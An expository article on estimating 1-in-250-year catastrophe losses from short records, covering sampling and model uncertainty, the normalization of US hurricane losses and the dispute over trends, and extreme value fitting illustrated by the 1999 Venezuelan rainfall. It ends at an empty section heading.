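# Calibrating the tails of catastrophe models when historical records are short

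## What a 1-in-250-year loss is and why decades of data cannot fix it

Catastrophe models estimate how much an insurer could lose to hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and other rare disasters. Don Friedman pioneered this kind of modeling at the Travelers Insurance Company in the 1960s, and the first specialist firm, AIR, opened in 1987, according to Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011). The models became standard after heavy losses in the early 1990s, including those from Hurricane Andrew in 1992 (Stephenson, Hunter and colleagues, *Towards a More Dynamical Paradigm for Natural Catastrophe Risk Modeling*, 2018). Insurers now use them to set prices, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and decide how much capital to hold.

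The capital decision depends on the tail of the loss distribution, which covers rare, very large events. A common reference point is the 250-year loss, which has a 0.4% chance of being exceeded in any year. Its return period, 250 years, is one divided by that probability. Records of disaster losses often cover only a few decades, so calibrating the tail requires other evidence about the events they leave out.

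### From simulated events to a 250-year loss

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) describes the parts of a typical model. The insurer supplies exposure data, which give each property's location, insured value and, where known, construction. The hazard module holds a synthetic event set, a long list of simulated storms or earthquakes with yearly rates, and calculates the intensity of the wind or ground shaking at each property in each event. Vulnerability curves convert that intensity into the share of the property's value lost. A financial module applies deductibles and limits and adds up the losses across policies. The result is an event loss table, in which each row lists a possible event, its yearly rate and its cost to the insurer. To turn the table into a distribution of yearly losses, the software can simulate thousands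 of versions of the coming year, drawing a random number of events for each and picking rows in proportion to their rates.

In 10,000 simulated years, 40 should exceed the 250-year loss. The modeler can rank the years by their costliest single event or by their total loss, and this choice affects which 40 those are. Ranking by single event gives the occurrence exceedance probability, the chance that at least one event in a year costs more than a given amount. Ranking by total gives the aggregate exceedance probability, the chance that the year's total loss exceeds that amount. In an illustrative table from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2026), the 250-year loss is $500 million for one event and $520 million for the whole year, while the ten-year losses are $3 million and $5 million. The gap is proportionally much wider at ten years, as expected if moderately bad years combine several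 events while most of the loss in extreme years comes from one.

Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the 250-year loss to insured property worldwide over a whole year at $606 billion, compared with $171 billion in an average year. Verisk's separate 250-year figures for five regions add up to $918 billion, which is more than the worldwide figure because the regions seldom have their extreme years together. Insurers therefore have to recalculate return-period losses for the combined portfolio instead of adding them. The same logic explains why "rare" losses seem to happen so often, which the Lloyd's Market Association illustrates with hundred-sided dice. A company exposed to ten unrelated combinations of region and hazard should expect at least one to pass its own 250-year level about once in 25 years.

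A 250-year loss is also defined for a particular portfolio, so the storm that causes it is not necessarily a 250-year storm. A Category 5 hurricane that skims the coast can cost less than a more common Category 3 that comes ashore. The figure also changes over time. Verisk's estimate of the global 250-year loss was $359 billion in 2021, and the company attributes the long rise in its estimates to more property in hazardous places, newly modeled regions, better data and revised views of the risk.

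### The arithmetic of short records

Modelers usually start by assuming that disasters above a given size follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Any one year then has a 99.6% chance of passing without a loss above the 250-year level. The chance of 50 years passing without one is 0.996^50, or 82%, so the chance of at least one in that time is about 18%.

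Counting events in a 50-year record cannot give the correct rate for a 1-in-250-year loss, which is 0.4% a year, because no whole number divided by 50 equals 0.4%. The estimate is zero if no such loss appears and 2% a year, five times too high, if one does, which happens about 16% of the time.

An empty record does hold some information, since it makes very high rates implausible. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of 50 empty years is (1 − p)^50, and this falls to 5% when p reaches 5.8%. Fifty years without an event thus exclude, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above 5.8%, or one in 17. A loss that an insurer has labeled 1-in-250 could be more than fourteen times as frequent as the label implies without contradicting the record. Longer records tighten the bound slowly:

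| Years of record | Chance that a loss above the 250-year level appears at least once | Highest yearly probability compatible with no event (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11% | 9.5% (1 in 11) |
| 50 | 18% | 5.8% (1 in 17) |
| 100 | 33% | 3.0% (1 in 34) |
| 250 | 63% | 1.2% (1 in 84) |
| 750 | 95% | 0.4% (1 in 250) |

Observing one event does not narrow the estimate much either. A single event in 50 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average interval between about 9 and about 2,000 years. The relative standard error of an estimated Poisson rate is one divided by the square root of the number of events, so a 20% standard error takes 25 events, or some 6,000 years of observation at one event every 250 years. The estimate would then have roughly a two-in-three chance of being within 20% of the true rate. Raising that chance to 95% would take nearly 100 events and 24,000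 years.

Hurricane modelers are better placed than this suggests, because every landfall adds something to what they know about storms in general. In 1999 Miller, in *Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization*, worked from about 210 landfalls in the eastern United States over 100 years, or roughly 2.1 a year. Let λ be that yearly rate, and F(l) the probability that a single landfall costs an insurer no more than l. The chance that at least one hurricane in a year costs more than l is then

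EP(l) = 1 − exp[−λ(1 − F(l))].

If EP(l) is 0.4%, then 1 − F(l) is about 0.0019. About one landfall in 500 therefore exceeds the 250-year loss, and the record contains 210 landfalls.

### Sampling uncertainty, model uncertainty and simulation noise

Miller estimated how far off results from such a record could be because of sampling uncertainty. The past century is one short sample of what could have happened, and another century of the same climate would have brought different storms. Miller fitted a curve to the losses per hurricane that a commercial model had simulated for each of three insurance portfolios. To simulate other possible histories, Miller then drew 210 random losses from the curve, refitted the curve to them, and repeated this 500 times. After combining the results with the uncertainty in the number of hurricanes a year, Miller found that the 90% band ran from about 0.5 to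 2.5 times the original estimate for return periods between 80 and 1,000 years. Nearly all of the band's width came from uncertainty in the severity of losses, because a century of counts gives a fairly good estimate of the yearly number of hurricanes.

Miller treats this band as a lower bound because it leaves out most of the model uncertainty, which is the error that comes from a model's form or parameters being wrong and remains however many years one simulates. Vulnerability curves are one source of this uncertainty. Dixon (2017), in *What do we know about the tail of the curve?*, used one firm's hurricane model to find which wind speeds cause the losses of a Florida portfolio. At return periods of 200 to 300 years, most of the loss came from winds above about 120 mph. Only about 0.5% of the wind data from hurricanes since 1999, around 50 zip codes, lay above that speed. In 2017, then,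 the vulnerability curves were based on almost no claims at the speeds that mattered most for solvency. Modelers have more high-wind claims now, from Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian, which came after Dixon wrote.

Differences between models give some idea of the problem's size. Eight global flood models differed by up to a factor of four in their estimates of China's flooded area and economic output at risk, according to a 2020 comparison cited by Dusseau (2026). Some insurers respond by running several models. *Hurricane Model Output 2026* (2026), from the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), reports results from four vendors' models for the same insured property. Agreement between vendors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guy Carpenter points out that they share some of their data and scientific methods, and models fitted to the same hurricane record can all be wrong in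 the same direction.

In 1999 Guy Carpenter also combined the sources of error, using assumed values for all but the sampling error. It estimated a 68% chance that the true 100-year hurricane loss for a national US portfolio lay between 50% and 230% of the modeled figure. For a portfolio confined to Florida, which has had about 30% of the major US landfalls, the part of the band due to sampling should be 1.8 times as wide. By 2011 the science had improved, but eleven more hurricane seasons had barely reduced the sampling error, because under the square-root rule, going from 100 years of data to 111 narrows the band by only about 5%. By then the three main vendors had given Florida's regulator their own uncertainty ranges for the state hurricane fund's 100-year loss. The ranges differed widely, and all were narrower than Guy Carpenter thought possible.

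Simulating more years reduces the noise in a catastrophe model's output but adds no data to the historical record. Verisk refers to a 100,000-year catalog, and about 400 of those years should exceed the 250-year loss, which is ample for locating that loss in the model's own output. Kaczmarska, Jewson and Bellone (2017), in *Quantifying the sources of simulation uncertainty in natural catastrophe models*, measured the noise that remains after a finite simulation. With 50,000 simulated years of European floods and a large country-wide portfolio, the standard error was typically 2–3% for the 50-year loss and 3–5% for the 500-year loss. For the average annual loss, they remark that simulating still more years would arguably be "spurious accuracy", given the other uncertainties.

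Simulating more years brings the output closer to what the fitted model implies. If the historical sample happened to contain too many severe storms, a million simulated years will reproduce that excess precisely. Miller compared simulation error with the error from a short historical record for a catastrophe bond, a security whose investors lose money if a specified disaster loss occurs. The rating agency's 99% confidence level for the bond's expected loss was 25% above its central estimate, but it covered only the noise from simulating 10,000 years. The corresponding margins for the short hurricane record, calculated on Miller's three portfolios, were 190% to 230%. Simulating 40,000 years would halve the rating agency's margin, but halving the margin from the historical record would take a record four times as long, or about four centuries.

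Vendors differ in whether their models' published ranges include the wider error. The flood-modeling company Fathom acknowledges in *Cat model uncertainty* (2026) that models often only partly capture lack of knowledge about the hazard, because building even one view of the hazard is expensive.

### Choosing a model with a short loss record

Past losses also enter a model through calibration. Many parameters have no firmly established value, and modelers adjust some of them until the modeled losses match a portfolio's past losses. In *Using an ensemble of flood catastrophe models*, presented at the 2025 assembly of the European Geosciences Union, Lamb, Haylock and colleagues describe a way to test this procedure. They treat calibration as choosing from an ensemble of many versions of one flood model, each with different values for the uncertain parameters. Ordinarily, a modeler picks the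 version that best matches history but cannot check whether its tail is right. Lamb and colleagues instead take one version as the truth, generate a short artificial loss record from it, and use that record to select a model from the ensemble. They can then compare the selected model's tail with the correct one. Their abstract identifies the short record as a major limitation of calibration, but it reports no results and does not quantify the resulting error.

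A simplified calculation illustrates the difficulty of such a test. Suppose a loss truly has a return period of 250 years, but a rival model puts it at 100 years. The probability of 50 years without the loss is 82% under the correct model and 61% under the rival, so the empty record favors the correct model by odds of only 1.35 to 1. In the 18% of cases where the loss does occur, the record favors the wrong model by more than 2 to 1. Real calibration also uses smaller losses, and 50 years may contain many of them, which can show that a model is wrong about ordinary floods. How much they reveal about the 250-year flood depends on how the model links frequent losses to rare ones, which a short record cannot check.

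### The assumption of a stable process

All of these calculations assume that the past and the coming year come from the same process. Miller states this assumption explicitly, as a stationary climate. Most methods for estimating the tail share it in some form, including extreme value distributions fitted to a single record. The Poisson process also assumes that events are independent. Stephenson and colleagues dispute this for European windstorms, whose yearly counts are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than counts of independent events at a constant rate would.

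The rate of Atlantic hurricanes has probably changed. Verisk explains that aerosol pollution cooled the sea surface from the 1960s through the 1980s and suppressed hurricanes, and that the ocean is extremely unlikely to return to those temperatures. The record from those decades may therefore be poor evidence about next year's hurricanes.

Discarding years that don't resemble the present increases the sampling error. The Lloyd's Market Association describes two ways of setting hurricane rates that were in use in 2013. One used all the available history, back to about 1850. The other, AIR's near-term rate, used only the years in which the Atlantic was in a warm phase like the present one. If half the years qualify, the sampling error grows by about 40%. Lengthening the record instead brings in less relevant years. The 6,000 years needed to estimate a 250-year rate precisely and directly would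 span large changes in the climate, the coastline and what is built along it.

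## Past losses restated at today's prices and exposure

The dollar cost of a 1926 hurricane is of little use to an insurer today because prices have risen and far more property stands on the coast. Normalization estimates what a past event would cost if it struck now. The standard method for US hurricanes dates from 1998. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Muller, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the storms of 1900 to 2022.

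### One storm worked through

The formula multiplies the damage reported at the time by three growth factors:

normalized loss = D × I × W × P

Here D is the original damage, I is inflation since then, W is growth in real wealth per person across the country, and P is population growth in the counties the storm affected.

Hurricane Alicia did $3 billion of damage in Texas in 1983. Prices rose by a factor of 2.48 between then and 2022. National wealth went from $12.6 trillion to $93.6 trillion, about 7.4 times as much, and dividing that by inflation and by the growth in the US population (1.44) leaves 2.07 for real wealth per person. The two affected counties, Brazoria and Galveston, grew from about 397,000 people to 745,000, a factor of 1.87. Alicia's normalized loss is therefore

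$3 billion × 2.48 × 2.07 × 1.87 = $28.8 billion.

W is already divided by inflation, so inflation cancels out of this product. This leaves the growth in national wealth, multiplied by how much faster the affected counties grew than the country. The method therefore assumes that the value of property per person on the Texas coast grew at the national rate.

Collins and Lowe (2001), in *A Macro Validation Dataset for U.S. Hurricane Models*, used housing units instead of population because coastal property has often grown faster than the number of residents. Using housing units hardly changes the restated loss for Alicia, but it lowers the loss for the Great Miami hurricane of 1926 from $207 billion to $178 billion. The figures from Muller and colleagues below also use housing units.

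### Choosing the counties

The local growth factor depends on which counties count as affected. Muller and colleagues draw a circle around each landfall point and count the coastal counties it touches as affected. The circle's radius is the distance from the storm's center to its strongest winds, a distance that the official hurricane database has only recently begun to include for old landfalls. This rule is consistent but narrow, since damaging winds in a Category 4 or 5 storm probably reach beyond the circle. Most of Hurricane Harvey's losses in 2017 also occurred outside the landfall counties.

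By this method Katrina, which struck in 2005, is the costliest US hurricane since 1900, at $234 billion. The 50 costliest storms add up to about $2.9 trillion, and the top ten make up roughly half of that. Weinkle and colleagues had arrived at a quite different ranking in 2018:

| Hurricane | Weinkle and colleagues, 2018 dollars (rank) | Muller and colleagues, 2022 dollars (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Katrina, 2005 | $119 billion (3rd) | $234 billion (1st) |
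| Great Miami, 1926 | $208 billion (1st) | $178 billion (2nd) |
| Harvey, 2017 | $62 billion (8th) | $161 billion (3rd) |
| Galveston, 1915 | $102 billion (5th) | $138 billion (4th) |
| Galveston, 1900 | $130 billion (2nd) | $53 billion (19th) |
| Alicia, 1983 | $13 billion (36th) | $29 billion (32nd) |

Consumer prices rose by only about 17.5% between the two reference years, so most of these differences have other causes. For Katrina, Muller and colleagues started from $125 billion of original damage, the current estimate of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), while Weinkle and colleagues used $82 billion. The two Galveston hurricanes had similar winds and central pressures, but the 1915 storm was wider, and only its circle reaches Harris County, which contains Houston. Houston's growth helps make the 1915 storm 2.6 times as costly as the 1900 one.

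Vessey, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability data to predict historical United States hurricane losses*, collected five sets of loss estimates and normalized them all in the same way. The normalized losses ranged from $190 billion to $290 billion for Katrina and from $90 billion to $190 billion for Harvey. These ranges reflect disagreement about the storms' original losses, even though both storms are recent and closely studied.

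### The dispute over a trend

If normalization removed all the growth in property, any remaining trend would show that hurricanes themselves had changed. Weinkle and colleagues found no trend in normalized losses since 1900. They took this as a sign that their method works, because the number and strength of hurricanes reaching the US coast show no significant trend either.

Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019), in *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900−2018*, measured hurricane damage by area and found that it had increased. EcoWatch's *Most Destructive Hurricanes Now 3x More Frequent Than They Were a Century Ago* (2019) gives the calculation for Hurricane Irma, which struck Florida in 2017. About 1.1 million people lived in the 10,000 square kilometers nearest the landfall, and the damage equaled 23% of their wealth, so Irma's area of total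 destruction was 2,300 square kilometers. A past loss restated in today's dollars depends on where people have moved since the storm, which adds noise to the series. The area measure avoids this by comparing damage with local wealth at the time.

The study covered 247 storms. The Los Angeles Times' *Hurricanes that cause major destruction are becoming more frequent, study says* (2019) reports that the top tenth, with areas above 467 square miles (about 1,200 square kilometers), had become 3.3 times as frequent over a century. Grinsted and colleagues attribute the increase to global warming and add that older dollar-based series also show it when limited to the largest losses. Phil Klotzbach, a hurricane scientist who worked on both the Weinkle and Muller series, told the newspaper that the air pressures of the most powerful US landfalls showed no such trend.

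In *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024) found that damage in dollars rose as well. A line fitted to their individual storms slopes downward, which they consider spurious because many small early storms are missing. They added up the damage in five-year blocks, whose totals small storms barely affect, and obtained growth of 1.06% a year, or a factor of 3.6 over the period. Chance alone would produce a slope that steep about 6% of the time.

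Willoughby and colleagues have stronger evidence from the costliest storms. Ten of the top 20 struck in 2000–2022. If the storms were spread evenly over the record, about four would be expected in those years, and the probability of ten or more would be 0.002. The Atlantic was then in a warm phase, which favors hurricanes, but such storms were still more than twice as frequent as in the warm phases of the twentieth century. The team chose 2000 as the starting year after seeing when the storms had struck, which somewhat overstates the result's significance, though they report that 1995 or 2004 would work as well. They also accept that fuller counting of damage and the concentration of wealth on the coast may explain part of the growth.

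Both studies that found a rise used a loss database from ICAT, a catastrophe insurer. In *Do Not Use the ICAT Hurricane Loss "Dataset"*, Pielke (2024) argued that the database is so flawed that journals should retract papers relying on it; a journal published the criticism in 2025. Pielke, a co-author of the Weinkle series, had helped to set up the original database and says that someone later replaced its losses from 1980 onward with figures from NOAA's list of billion-dollar disasters. Those figures count more kinds of damage, including payments by the National Flood Insurance Program, which did not exist before 1968. The database also has 50 more loss estimates than the official record, and their origin is unknown. Before normalization, its losses total 112% of the official ones for 1900–1979 and 141% for 1980–2017. Pielke argues that this jump fully explains the rise.

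Those two ratios imply a jump of about 26% in 1980. By a rough calculation, a jump of that size in an otherwise level series would produce a fitted trend of about 0.25% a year, a quarter of what Willoughby and colleagues found. Their later check suggests that the choice of data has a larger effect than the jump. When they repeated the analysis with the Weinkle data in *Reply to Pielke (2025)*, the growth rate fell to 0.6% a year and was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in the most damaging storms remained significant.

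Willoughby and colleagues also criticize the Weinkle data. The data include substitute values for 39 storms that had no damage estimate, 20 of which have the same value of $287 million, and the figures for Katrina, Harvey and Irma are far below the National Hurricane Center's best estimates.

Much of the disagreement is about whether each loss estimate should be as complete as possible or comparable with the others. The official $125 billion may be the best estimate of what Katrina cost and still be a poor figure to compare with 1926, when nobody counted damage as fully. Muller and colleagues, whose sources also change in 1980, chose not to fit a trend line.

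Insurers cannot avoid this dispute entirely, because it affects even the average loss. If damage has grown by 1.06% a year, the expected loss today is about 1.8 times the 1900–2022 average. If it has grown by 0.6% a year, the expected loss is about 1.4 times that average, and if there is no trend, the average needs no correction.

### What the adjustment leaves out

Normalization treats houses in 2022 as no sturdier than those the storm originally hit. Florida now has some of the strictest building codes in the United States, so this assumption probably biases a restated loss for 1926 upward. Normalizations of Australian losses already adjust for the better construction that followed new standards in the 1970s, and Muller and colleagues are working on a similar adjustment for the United States.

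Normalization also scales up a past flood loss without allowing for the chance that flood defenses hold, which a catastrophe model can include. In 2020 the reinsurer Swiss Re modeled a storm like Katrina with current property and New Orleans's strengthened levees, and concluded that the cost could exceed $175 billion. Katrina's normalized loss is $234 billion. Muller and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the levee failures of 2005, which flooded 80% of the city.

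Other omissions make estimates of old losses too low. Repair costs jump when a disaster overwhelms local builders, and the effect may be larger now that more people live on the coast. Early records are also incomplete. Willoughby and colleagues count 5.75 damaging storms per five years before 1940 and 13.47 afterward. Most of the missing storms were probably small, but the records of large ones have gaps too. The official report on the 1900 Galveston hurricane mentioned inland damage but gave a figure only for Galveston Island.

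Galveston also shows why the location of new property within a county matters. The 1900 destruction was worst in the island city, whose population grew by only 26% between 1900 and 2010, while the mainland part of the county grew 6.6-fold and Harris County 64-fold. The ICAT database scales the 1900 loss by the population of both counties, although much of that growth took place away from the island and the city has since built a seawall. Its estimate is $172 billion, more than three times the figure from Muller and colleagues.

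### What the series can test in a model

Collins and Lowe assembled their normalized insured losses for 1900–1999 so that outsiders could check the overall results of a proprietary hurricane model against history. The average yearly loss is the easiest figure to compare. Losses from the 50 storms in the newer series average about $24 billion a year. These are economic losses, so an insurer would first have to remove the uninsured part. If storms strike independently, the spread of those 50 losses implies a standard error of about 18%, and a 95% range of roughly $15 billion to $32 billion. The record can therefore be used to detect a model whose average is half or double the true one, but not one that is 20% off. The range is probably too narrow, because hurricane losses have a heavy tail and one unprecedented storm could move the average considerably.

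Shorter records are even less reliable. *Principles of Model Validation* (2012), by the model vendor RMS, lists averages from limited periods as an example of a misleading comparison. In a recent test on flood insurance, Dusseau found that three vendors' loss rates were within 4% of the National Flood Insurance Program's historical losses. First Street's were higher nationally, and Karen Clark & Company's were lower in Florida. Modelers often calibrate to past losses, so such close agreement is weak evidence about the tail.

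The series can also test how often a model produces large but fairly frequent losses. The counts below come from the list of Muller and colleagues, and the ranges assume a Poisson process:

| Normalized loss from one storm | Storms in 123 years | Average interval | 95% range for the true interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50 billion | 21 | 6 years | 4 to 9 years |
| Above $100 billion | 9 | 14 years | 7 to 30 years |
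| Above $200 billion | 1 | 123 years | 22 to about 4,900 years |

A model that produced a $50 billion storm only once in 20 years would clearly fail this test. For a $200 billion storm, a model that produced one every 30 years and a model that produced one every 1,000 years would both pass. A 123-year record has only a 39% chance of containing a loss above the 250-year level, so it cannot show whether Katrina's loss was that rare.

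An insurer with a regional portfolio has even less data. Tampa's last direct landfall was in 1921, and Muller and colleagues estimate that storm's losses at only $7.3 billion today. Only the outer edge of its strongest winds reached Tampa's county. Normalization updates the property in a past storm's path but keeps the path the same, so the series contains almost no evidence about what a direct hit on Tampa would cost.

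## Extreme value statistics fitted to a single record

The 250-year level of floods, storms or losses usually exceeds the largest event on record. Extreme value statistics estimates that level by fitting a curve to only the highest recorded values and extending it beyond them. A curve fitted to all the data gives poor estimates of extremes because its shape depends mostly on ordinary days. *Report on Extreme Events for Insurers* (Shang and Vincelli, 2015) gives an example from the stock market. The Dow Jones index fell 12% on October 29, 1929, and 23% in one day in 1987. If daily changes followed a normal distribution, the 12% fall should happen once in 10^30 years.

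Two theorems describe the distribution that the highest values should follow. One covers the largest value in each year, and the other covers every value above a high threshold.

### The two limit theorems

Let M be the largest of m daily rainfall totals. M tends to rise as m grows, so the theorem about maxima subtracts a centering constant b and divides by a scaling constant a, both of which depend on m. Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943 worked out what happens to (M − b)/a as m increases. If its distribution settles on a limit, and the limit is not a single fixed value, then it must belong to one family, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Nobody knows a and b in practice, so the modeler absorbs them into a location μ and a scale σ for the yearly maximum:

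P(M ≤ z) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The shape parameter ξ sets how slowly the tail falls off. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}, the Gumbel distribution.

The theorem about thresholds concerns the amount by which a daily total X exceeds a level u. As u rises toward the highest possible value, the distribution of this excess approaches the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/τ)^(−1/ξ)

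Here ξ has the same value as in the GEV distribution, and τ is a scale that depends on the threshold. At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/τ). A year with five storms above the threshold gives five excesses but only one yearly maximum, so the threshold method uses more of the record.

Both theorems assume that the observations come from one unchanging distribution and are independent, or that any dependence between them fades quickly. The tail must also be regular enough for a limit to exist, which *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) describes as a very mild condition. The theorems describe a limit, but in practice a year of daily data contains only 365 values. The shape that fits best at the levels the data reach generally differs from the limiting one, so extrapolation far beyond the data is biased even if every other assumption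 holds.

### From a fitted curve to a 250-year level

The T-year level z_T is the value that the yearly maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. Setting the GEV formula equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for z gives

z_T = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

or, when ξ = 0, z_T = μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)]. For a threshold fit with an average of λ excesses a year, the corresponding formula is approximately u + (τ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1].

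Suppose that yearly maximum rainfall at some gauge has location 100 mm and scale 30 mm. For T = 250, −ln(1 − 1/T) is 0.004008. If the shape is 0.1, raising this to the power −0.1 gives 1.737, and the 250-year level is 100 + 300 × 0.737 = 321 mm. Other shapes give very different answers:

| Shape parameter | 10-year level | 50-year level | 250-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 160 mm | 197 mm | 227 mm | 250 mm |
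| 0 | 168 mm | 217 mm | 266 mm | 307 mm |
| 0.1 | 176 mm | 243 mm | 321 mm | 399 mm |
| 0.3 | 196 mm | 322 mm | 524 mm | 794 mm |

A negative shape ξ implies an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ, which is 400 mm for a shape of −0.1, but a fitted limit is not evidence of a physical one. With a shape of zero, the tail has no limit but thins exponentially, so each doubling of the return period adds about the same amount, 21 mm here. With a positive shape, the tail falls off as a power of the rainfall, x^(−1/ξ), so each doubling of the return period eventually multiplies the rainfall level by 2^ξ, or 1.23 for a shape of 0.3.

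The four curves lie within 36 mm of each other at a return period of ten years, where a few decades of data can partly check them. At 250 years, the highest is more than twice the lowest.

The shape is hard to estimate precisely from a single record. For n independent excesses and a shape ξ above −0.5, the large-sample standard error of the usual estimate is (1 + ξ)/√n. With a shape of 0.1 and 50 excesses, this is about 0.16, which gives a 95% range for the shape of about −0.2 to 0.4. If the location and scale in the example stay fixed, the 250-year level could be anywhere from about 200 to 700 mm. A full fit would narrow the range of levels somewhat, because samples that give too high a shape tend to give too low a scale. Reducing the standard error of the shape to 0.05 would take nearly 500 excesses.

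### Choosing the threshold and estimating the parameters

The generalized Pareto distribution may not apply above a low threshold, but raising the threshold leaves fewer excesses to fit. If the distribution holds above one threshold, it also holds above every higher one with the same shape parameter, and the average excess changes linearly with the threshold. To find a compromise, modelers therefore plot the estimated shape parameter and the average excess against the threshold, and look for the lowest threshold beyond which the shape parameter is steady and the average excess follows a straight line.

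Wet days also come in runs, which breaks the assumption of independence. The common remedy is to treat excesses within a few days of each other as one cluster and keep only the largest. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, warn that a poor choice of the threshold or the gap used to separate clusters can make the results unreliable.

Most analysts then estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, which selects the values under which the observed data are most probable. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, set out a version for daily rainfall. A day above the threshold contributes the probability density of its exact total to the likelihood. Days below the threshold are treated as censored, meaning that each contributes only the probability of falling below it.

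Belzile and Davison conclude that maximum likelihood fits to small samples tend to underestimate extreme events when projected far into the tail. They simulated samples of 20 to 50 excesses from known generalized Pareto distributions, and the estimated shape was too low more often than not. The estimated scale came out too high, which partly compensated. They also advise against intervals of "estimate plus or minus two standard errors", because the uncertainty about a rare level extends much further upward than downward.

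### Bayesian prediction and informative priors

Maximum likelihood gives one best-fitting curve, and a return level read from that curve does not account for the chance that the curve is wrong. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes the analyst's beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives, after normalization, a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of parameters is given the data. The predictive probability of exceeding some level is the average of the exceedance probabilities under all these combinations, weighted by their plausibility.

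This averaging usually makes extreme events look more likely. In the rainfall example, the 250-year level for a shape of 0.1 is 321 mm. Suppose the analyst considers shapes of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 equally plausible. The yearly probability of exceeding 321 mm is almost zero under the lowest shape, 0.4% under the middle one and 2.0% under the highest. The average is 0.8%, so the predictive return period of 321 mm is about 120 years instead of 250.

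An informative prior adds knowledge from outside the record. Sisson and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the physical processes behind the extremes, and gauges elsewhere in the region are another possible source. Such a prior can easily outweigh the data. If the prior for the shape parameter has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 50 excesses give an estimate with a standard error of 0.16, the combined standard deviation is about 0.085, and the prior has 72% of the weight. The added precision helps if the prior is right, but the site's own record can do little to correct a wrong one.

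Sisson and colleagues mostly used flat priors, which favor no particular value and can produce very high predictions. Their 35 yearly rainfall maxima from San Juan airport in Puerto Rico gave a shape parameter of 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20. The 100-year daily total was 232 mm under a Gumbel fit, 326 mm under a GEV fit by maximum likelihood and 416 mm under the Bayesian GEV model. At 1,000 years the estimates were 312, 609 and 1,404 mm. Hydrologists objected that such high predictions may be physically unrealistic, and Sisson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot always afford to build for them.

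### The Venezuelan rainfall of December 1999

In mid-December 1999, three days of rain fell on the coast of Venezuela after an unusually wet fortnight. The gauge at Maiquetía airport, near Caracas, recorded 120, 410.4 and 290 mm on successive days. Landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people in the state of Vargas.

The airport had daily rainfall totals from January 1961 and yearly maxima from 1951. The 410.4 mm that fell on December 15 was almost three times the previous daily maximum. Hydrologists had fitted a Gumbel distribution to the yearly maxima, and the fit passed the standard checks. The December total had a return period of more than 17 million years under that distribution.

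Some evidence of larger storms existed outside the daily series. Belzile and Davison mention reports from the floods of February 1951, when 282 mm fell at Maiquetía over consecutive days. A station in the mountains between the airport and Caracas recorded 529 mm in a single day.

Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, went back to the earlier data and argued that the disaster was much more plausible than the Gumbel analysis implied. They replaced the Gumbel distribution with the full GEV family, used daily totals as well as yearly maxima, averaged over parameter uncertainty and allowed the tail to differ between two seasons. The model estimated the dates on which the seasons changed. Sisson and colleagues list the return periods from successive versions, and Süveges and Davison later added two fits of their own:

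| Model fitted without December 1999 | Return period of 410.4 mm in a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 17.6 million years | Sisson and colleagues |
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 2.17 million years | Sisson and colleagues |
| GEV, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 4,280 years | Sisson and colleagues |
| GEV, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 660 years | Sisson and colleagues |
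| Daily totals, one season, Bayesian | 260 years | Sisson and colleagues |
| Daily totals, two seasons, Bayesian | 130.5 years | Sisson and colleagues |
| December–April totals above the 97th percentile, maximum likelihood | about 600 years | Süveges and Davison |
| December–April totals above the 99th percentile, maximum likelihood | about 30 million years | Süveges and Davison |

The largest change came from dropping the Gumbel distribution, which fixes the shape at zero, and estimating the shape from the data instead. This shortened the return period by a factor of about 4,000. On a Gumbel curve, a rainfall total becomes about ten times rarer with every additional 2.3 scale units, so a total far above the record soon looks impossible. Averaging over uncertainty then shortened the return period by a factor of six, and using daily data and accounting for the seasons together shortened it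 by a factor of five. An event with a return period of 130 years has about a one in three chance of occurring within 50 years.

Coles, Pericchi and Sisson (2003), in *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling*, reached much the same conclusion for rain accumulated over several days, calling the event "extreme, but not implausible" given the historical evidence. Coles and Pericchi suggest that building to standards derived from such an analysis might have reduced the damage.

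These models used only data from before the disaster, but the statisticians chose them afterward. The method also tends to give higher risks than a Gumbel fit at any site, so it will look good wherever a disaster has just occurred. Sisson and colleagues give a second example from Lake Managua in Nicaragua, where Hurricane Mitch in 1998 brought more than double the previous maximum volume of water. The return period of that volume was about 824,000 years under a Gumbel fit, 916 years under a GEV fit and 311 years with Bayesian averaging. An unpublished study had earlier made the Gumbel curve fit by deleting the smaller observations. Both cases are good evidence against assuming a shape parameter of zero, but we cannot learn from disaster sites alone how often the Bayesian figures are too high.

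### Clusters and mixed storm types

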